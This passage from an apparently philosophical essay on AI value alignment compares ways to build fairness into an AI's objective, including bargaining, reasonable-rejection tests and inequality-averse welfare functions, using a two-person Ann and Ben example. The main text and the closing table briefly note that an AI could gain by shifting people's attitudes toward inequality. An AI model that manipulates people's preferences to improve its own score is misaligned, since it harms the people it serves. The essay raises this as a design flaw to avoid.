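Gabriel and Keeling (2025) take a similar view in *A Matter of Principle?*. They criticize two common targets for alignment, human intentions and the ideal of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. They argue that both give incomplete guidance when an AI affects several parties, and that neither gives enough weight to the need to justify the AI's actions to those parties. They would instead align AI with principles that come out of a fair process. In other work, Gabriel argues that in some settings AI must also promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst-off members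 of society.

The verdict on Ann and Ben depends on the process. Suppose they bargain, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Ben has no reason to accept option A because he gains nothing from it, but both gain from option B. But if Ann owned the 10 units at the start, she would have no reason to accept B, so the designer has to decide which starting point is fair.

A stricter test, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also discuss, accepts only principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Ann gets 6 units less under B than under A, and Ben gets 4 units less under A than under B. Ann has the stronger objection if strength depends on the size of the loss, but Ben does if it depends on how little a person ends up with. Someone must decide which kind of objection matters more before the test can select B.

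People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that an AI can follow norms people would hypothetically accept, and that people can use separate systems when their choices hardly affect one another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards when the effects are serious. Separate systems cannot help Ann and Ben, because what one gets affects what is left for the other. And if one observer thinks Ann deserves 8 units while two think she deserves 5, it is unclear what all three would accept.

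In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the research group MINT summarizes a paper by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, who are more pessimistic. They examine crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. They conclude that none of these gives an AI's answers enough justification or political legitimacy when reasonable people disagree about morality.

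Even principles that people agree on need interpretation. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, cites evidence that the stated principles conflict or favour neither answer in a substantial portion of the data used to train models on people's preferences. Ann and Ben might agree both to reward production and to leave nobody with nothing. If Ann produced all 10 units, these two principles conflict, and the AI has to decide how much she should give up.

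### The approaches compared

The table compares the original proposal with these four approaches. In the table, the welfare function and the separate fairness score use payoffs. If they used utilities that already included people's dislike of inequity, the AI could count the same inequality twice and could again gain by changing how people feel.

| Approach | Counted twice | Conflicting views | Nobody minds | Incentive to change minds | Fair chances |
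|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Yes, if the welfare function adds priority for the same reason | The result depends on how the AI measures each person's loss | No protection | Yes, when caring less about gaps raises the best score | Count only if outcomes record them and people care |
| Inequality-averse welfare function | No | The designer chooses the degree of aversion | Ben is still protected | None | Count if the function uses expected payoffs |
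| Unfairness as a harm | Only if Ben's distress repeats the same harm | People disagree about claims and fault | The harm still counts | None from the harm itself | Broome's theory supports lotteries; Temkin's complaints concern who is worse off |
| Separate score or limit | No | The designer chooses the measure and its weight or limit | The score or limit still applies | None from the fairness term | Count if the measure covers chances |
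| Acceptable principles | No sum in which to count twice | People need a real or hypothetical agreement | Ben is protected if the principle does not depend on his objecting | Possible, if the AI can influence what people accept | Count if the principles require them |
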